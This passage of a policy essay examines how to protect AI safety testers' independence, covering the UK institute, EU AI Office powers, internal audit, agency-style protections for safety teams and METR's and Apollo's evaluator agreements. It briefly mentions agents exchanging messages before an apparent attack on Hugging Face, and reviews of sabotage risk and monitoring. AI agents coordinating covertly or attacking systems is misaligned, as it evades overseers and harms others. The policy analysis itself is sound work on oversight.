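Lord Holmes has proposed a compromise in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026). His bill would create a statutory AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators, find gaps between them and monitor systemic risks. Parliament could let such an authority compel companies to provide their models while the institute continued to test them. The testers would then have reliable access without having to decide on penalties.

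The government has moved towards legislation but has not committed to it. In August, Narayan told Reuters that he would consider regulation to force testing before release if needed, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. His October plans included possible changes to a cybersecurity bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. At the end of November, Burnham was still asking companies to cooperate.

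### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is a directorate in the Commission's digital policy department. In 2024 the Commission chose one of its own officials, Lucilla Sioli, as the office's first director. A serious finding by the office's testers would normally go to the director, then to the head of the department and the commissioner responsible for technology. The office also promotes European AI, so its managers must balance growth against safety, much as British ministers do. Many of its technical specialists are on temporary contracts and have less job security than permanent EU officials.

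A lead scientific adviser guides the office on how to test models. The AI Act gives the adviser no power over decisions, so the adviser's influence depends on whether managers listen.

The scientific panel of independent experts has a firmer position because the Act itself provides for it. The Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and take no instructions from anyone. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". It can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer.

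Such an alert lets outside experts bypass cautious managers, but the Commission does not have to act on it, and the Act does not require anyone to publish it. An expert who wants a second term may also hesitate to annoy the Commission, which decides on reappointment.

The law gives the Commission four main powers over developers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office:

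1. It can demand documents and other information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

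Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion now risks a fine of up to €600 million if it refuses access. The AI Office therefore depends much less on companies' goodwill than the British institute does. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. This right protects it from arbitrary decisions but may delay the outcome for years.

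Access required by law may still come later than voluntary access. The AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before release. If one of the office's testers found the pathogen capability four days before a launch, the Commission would struggle to complete a formal evaluation in time. The office would have to persuade the company to wait, much as the British institute would.

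The Commission also has reason to hesitate before using its powers, because it negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has repeatedly attacked European rules on American technology companies. The commissioners might decide that a fine isn't worth a new tariff, even if they accept everything their testers found. In early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use them.

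### Six ways to protect a testing body

Governments have found ways to protect auditors, investigators and forecasters who deliver bad news. The table lists six of these protections, with an example of a body that has each one.

| Protection | Pressure it blocks | Cost in accountability or speed | A body that has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founding statute | Ministers abolish the body or change its job by announcement | Legislators must act before an outdated mandate can change | Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances |
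| A fixed term for its head | A government quietly replaces a head who reports bad news | A poor head may stay for years | The US Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a single 15-year term |
| Dismissal only for cause | Leaders threaten to dismiss the head over a finding | Elected leaders cannot remove someone merely because they have lost confidence in them | The European Data Protection Supervisor, whom only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss |
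| A protected budget | Ministers punish the body by cutting its money | The government cannot easily move money to a more urgent need | Britain's National Audit Office, whose budget a parliamentary commission examines |
| A default of publication | Officials bury a finding or delay it until it no longer matters | Editing out dangerous details takes time, and mistakes could help attackers | Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch |
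| A legal right of access | Companies withhold models or threaten to do so | Formal requests and appeals are slow, and companies may share only what the law requires | The EU AI Office |

The British institute has none of these six protections. The AI Office has the right of access. The AI Act would prevent the Commission from abandoning its duties, but the Commission could reorganise the office.

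Some of the protections do little on their own. A fixed term won't reassure a director whom a minister can dismiss early. A renewable term also gives the director a reason to please ministers as it nears its end, so a single long term is safer. A right of access is of little use to a body that cannot afford enough testers.

Britain could protect the institute's findings while keeping it in government. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, but the law guarantees the independence of its investigations. Its inspectors have a right to examine wreckage and flight recorders and must publish a final report. They aim to prevent future accidents and do not assign blame, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate. Unlike accident inspectors, AI testers have to judge a danger before anyone has been hurt.

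Parliament could copy much of this for the institute while leaving ministers in charge of its broad priorities. A publication deadline like the one Congress could set for the US centre would work here too, perhaps 30 days after a model's release. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can already read secret material, could check what the director left out.

A British right of access would be less effective against pressure from the US government. Parliament could ban a company from selling a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, but it could not make the US government let the company share the model. The company might then keep the model out of Britain, and the institute would still be unable to test it.

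## Would internal audit or outside evaluators make the checks more independent?

A developer can protect its testers without waiting for a government to act. It can set up an internal audit team, or give its safety staff the kind of job security that staff at some public agencies have had. It can also bring in outsiders to check the work, as Anthropic and OpenAI began to do more seriously in autumn 2026.

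### How internal audit would work

The head of an internal audit team, usually called the chief audit executive, tells the board how far to trust the company's risk assessments. In Schuett's plan, this person reports to the board separately from the chief risk officer, and keeps senior managers informed but does not report to them.

Schuett doesn't specify who should appoint the chief auditor. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, expects the board to approve both the appointment and any dismissal. Without that rule, a chief executive who disliked one audit could replace the auditor before the next.

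In Schuett's proposal, a written charter allows the auditors to read documents, attend meetings and question staff. If a manager refuses them access, they tell the board. They might recalculate a risk estimate themselves, or ask an engineer to break a safety rule on purpose to see whether anyone notices. He suggests starting with a chief auditor and two full-time staff.

Gomez and colleagues sort audits by what they examine. A model-level audit checks whether the company's tests measure what they should and whether its filters block what they should. A system-level audit covers the controls around the model, such as who can use it before release and how staff respond to an incident. A governance-level audit looks at who approved a release and what they knew.

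Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a launch and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and stay relevant for longer. If a manager changed "substantial" to "limited" in a tester's report, a governance audit could reveal the change by comparing the tester's draft with the version the directors received, but only a model-level audit could establish which word was right.

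The chief auditor proposes a plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. In Gomez and colleagues' illustrative plan, auditors spend 100 days on the company's cyber tests, 100 on its filters and 80 on its response to incidents. Two full-time auditors could do this in a year and have some time left for emergencies.

The same paper includes an invented finding that shows how auditors follow a problem until someone fixes it. A company deletes its conversation logs before investigators can study an incident. The auditors rate the problem as medium, explain that it makes another such incident more likely, and recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. Managers say what they will do and by when, and the report names the information security team as responsible. The auditors can't close the finding until they have evidence of the fix.

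This procedure works better for a weak test or a missing log than for a pathogen capability discovered four days before a launch. Auditors can't stop the launch either. Schuett says the chief auditor must go to the board if managers accept a risk the auditor considers unacceptable, but the directors may accept it too.

### Expertise, cost and box-ticking

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Sharing secrets with its own auditors is safer, and they can learn how staff actually work, but outsiders may think the company is just checking itself. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may also hope to sell the company consulting, as Enron's auditors did. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal chief auditor who can call in outside specialists. Auditors who come from the safety team should wait before checking controls they helped design.

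Few people know both auditing and AI. A former bank auditor might follow the paperwork perfectly but miss that the model was tested on the wrong questions. Schuett doubts that any candidate has all the qualities he lists, and suggests training some professional auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

Audits also take up time that safety staff could spend making models safer. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, and that redoing the work could have added weeks or months. He welcomes such a delay, but a company racing competitors to release a model may not.

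A yearly audit may be too slow, and a special review takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had started a special review when a team noticed agents exchanging messages in May 2026, the review might have finished before the attack on Hugging Face in July. A review started after the warning of 27 June would have been too late. Gomez and colleagues also discuss continuous auditing, in which software checks controls automatically, but someone then has to audit the software.

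The most serious objection is that a company can satisfy its auditors without becoming safer. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it left known security holes open, and attackers used them in 2017. An auditor who only read the policies would have found little wrong. If auditors can't see a model's logs or test results, they should tell the board that their assurance is limited. Otherwise the audit could reassure directors who would have asked more questions without it.

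Schuett cites a survey of 51 specialists in which 86% agreed that companies building AGI should have an internal audit team. The survey measured professional opinion, so it doesn't show that internal audit reduces accidents. American banks forced to appoint risk officers did not clearly become safer, and an AI company could likewise appoint a chief auditor and ignore her.

### Safety staff with the protections of a public agency

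An auditor checks the safety team's work but does not protect the team itself. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposes protecting the team by copying agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and the Fed pays its costs from interest on the securities it holds.

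Caputo applied this to OpenAI as it was in 2024. At that time, the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, the members changed every year, and nothing protected them from removal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it relied for information on a group that the chief executive controlled. Caputo suggested that the board ratify appointments, that members be protected from dismissal, and that OpenAI pay for the work from a separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth.

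Fourteen years would be far too long in a field that changes this fast, but a single term of four or five years would cover many launches. The fund is harder to design because safety staff need computing power as well as salaries. Gomez and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year. If the fund bought safety staff a tenth as much computing power as the company uses for training, then at fourfold growth the same amount would equal 2.5% of the company's use after one year and about 0.6% after two. Guaranteeing the team a share of the company's computing power would prevent this decline, but would tie the team's resources to the growth that Caputo wanted to keep out of its budget.

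Companies also differ from agencies in who can remove the protections. Congress wrote the agencies' protections into law, but the Supreme Court still removed those of the Federal Trade Commission, another of Caputo's examples, in 2026. A company's protections are usually in rules that its own directors can rewrite. They would be harder to remove if they were in a contract with an outside party, such as OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general.

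Formal power also depends on whether people accept its use. OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they could not run the company without the staff who threatened to leave. A safety head with a five-year term could face the same problem if most researchers thought her decision would ruin them.

The case for independence is in one respect stronger in a company than in government, because a president can argue that voters chose him to direct the agencies, while a chief executive has no such mandate and may profit from a decision that safety staff oppose. Caputo accepts that protected teams would slow decisions and use money that could go towards useful products. He thinks companies with such teams would still need outside regulation.

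### The terms of METR's reviews

Outside evaluators depend on a developer for access, though not for promotion. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an example of how access terms work in practice.

For the first review, Anthropic gave a small METR team its unredacted report in August 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the team could ask for more evidence and comment publicly on the planned redactions. The team considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the public's interest outweighed the company's, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements. It concluded that the redactions were reasonable.

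A mutual non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. According to METR, both sides understood that Anthropic would check for leaked secrets and that the conclusions did not need its approval, and Anthropic changed nothing. But this understanding was informal, and METR largely agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. A finding of serious danger would have tested the arrangement more.

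METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's written answers, to check whether the answers were true. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR couldn't directly verify some of the company's estimates.

The review still improved the report. When METR asked for more detail about one answer, Anthropic investigated, found that the answer might have been wrong, and revised parts of the report. METR listed 23 problems in an earlier version of its review and 12 in the last, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

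Later reviews had similar terms. In March 2026, METR (2026) again saw an unredacted report and judged the redactions by four criteria. For another review that spring, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed the reviewers five passages missing from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) published both the original and updated reviews and described the differences, so readers can look for signs that it softened its criticism.

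Funding can make an evaluator less independent even when nobody edits its report. METR has acknowledged that AI companies gave it computing credits for earlier research. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. If that money comes from people with no stake in the developers, METR can do without the developers' goodwill. Smaller evaluators may not be able to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

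### The pledges to embed evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit if developers embedded evaluators, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

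Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control. Three weeks later, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

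On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get employee-level access. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

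These terms are much better than those in the 2025 agreement, but METR is the only evaluator that has them. Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedding firms that have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a developer they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the executives who run the joint business have a reason to keep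 Anthropic happy.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

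| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication | Planned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk staff | METR decides; Anthropic can ask for narrow removals | Unclear |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, as first announced | Unclear; Anthropic has reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators | Unclear |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission | Unclear |
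| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed questions, models and periods | Apollo decides its conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Transluce expects to report to the company and the public | Six weeks |

A developer can limit an outside evaluator without interfering with its conclusions, as Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may question, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can also withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain these limits publicly an essential part of the deal. If Apollo reports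 that it found no problem, such an explanation lets readers see how much OpenAI allowed it to examine.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks. A short pilot is a sensible way to test security and working methods, but an evaluator who hopes for a second contract has a reason to be agreeable during the first.

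Embedded evaluators also need employees to talk to them. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. After his dismissal from OpenAI, Mikita Balesni said that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, employees who know about a problem might not tell evaluators, even those working in the same building.

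Anthropic compares METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. However, those inspectors work for an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot remove them. METR can publish its objections but cannot give Anthropic orders. Evaluators who spend months with a developer's staff may also come to share the staff's view of the evidence, as auditors sometimes do with clients.

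### Duties from outside the company

Companies can easily promise voluntary oversight, and by December 2025 all 12 developers with published safety policies had included some form of accountability in them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A duty imposed from outside can make it harder for a company to abandon such a promise when a finding is inconvenient.

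The White House accord of September 2026 adds public pressure but no penalty. According to CNBC, it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The word "or" gives companies a lot of freedom, because an evaluator may test one model for one danger, while an auditor might check whether the company follows its whole safety framework. OpenAI says its pilots support its commitments under the accord, and nobody has the power to rule that the pilots are too narrow.

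The EU's Code of Practice deals more directly with the company's internal structure. Signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and must give the people responsible adequate resources. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer, which would make it harder for a company to leave the job to someone with no staff.

Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. Because the audits would be mandatory, a company couldn't cancel them after a bad one. But if major models keep appearing about every 110 days, about three will come out between audits, so the audits would be better suited to judging a company's procedures than to judging any particular launch.

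California's AB 1405 deals with a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help the public find out who does this work and complain about those who do it badly, but it doesn't change who chooses and pays the auditors. A state could change that by assigning a registered auditor to each developer and paying from a central fund, as in the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors. At first, though, it would have very few qualified evaluators to choose from.

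### Rebuilding one company's safety function

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has a safety head who reports to the product chief. The product chief sets her pay and budget, can dismiss her, and passes her findings to the board. He receives a bonus if the next model launches by the end of June. Her team finds that the model gives dangerous help in 24 of 40 trials, and he wants the report to call this "limited". The table adds one protection at a time and keeps the earlier ones in place.

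| Protection added | Pressure it removes | Pressure or weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She reports findings directly to the board | The product chief can no longer rewrite or hold back her report | He can still punish her, so she may soften it herself |
| 2. The board appoints her for a single five-year term, sets her pay and can dismiss her only for cause | She no longer needs his approval to keep her job | He controls her computing power and may leave her time for only ten trials |
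| 3. The board guarantees her a budget and a share of computing power | He can no longer starve her team | Her Larkfield shares may fall if the launch is late |
| 4. Larkfield replaces her shares with cash | She no longer loses money from a delay | She may share the product team's assumptions, and nobody checks her methods |
| 5. Internal auditors test her methods and follow up her findings | Managers can no longer quietly forget a promised fix | The auditors work for Larkfield, and the public learns nothing |
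| 6. Outside evaluators can examine the models and publish | The directors can no longer keep every bad result secret | Larkfield picks the evaluators and may not renew their contract |
| 7. A public body chooses the evaluators and the law guarantees their access | Larkfield can no longer replace a critical evaluator | The directors can read the finding and launch anyway |

Larkfield should take the first two steps together. If it took only the first, the product chief would learn of her unwelcome report at a board meeting and set her pay a few weeks later. The first two steps cost little money, although he would lose some control over his schedule. The third step is expensive because the computing power could otherwise train or run products.

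Internal audit and outside evaluation, the fifth and sixth steps, would probably do little about a danger that the safety head's team found four days before the launch, because auditors and evaluators need weeks. They would help more with the tests for the next model. The best-known pledges of autumn 2026 concern outside evaluation. If Larkfield began with that step and left the safety head under the product chief, six talented outsiders might spend four months studying results that her team had already learned to soften.

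Even after all seven steps, Larkfield could lawfully release the model. To change that, it could require a committee's approval for every launch, much as OpenAI's SSC can halt one. The product chief would then have less reason to pressure the safety head and more to pressure the committee, so its members would need many of the same protections.
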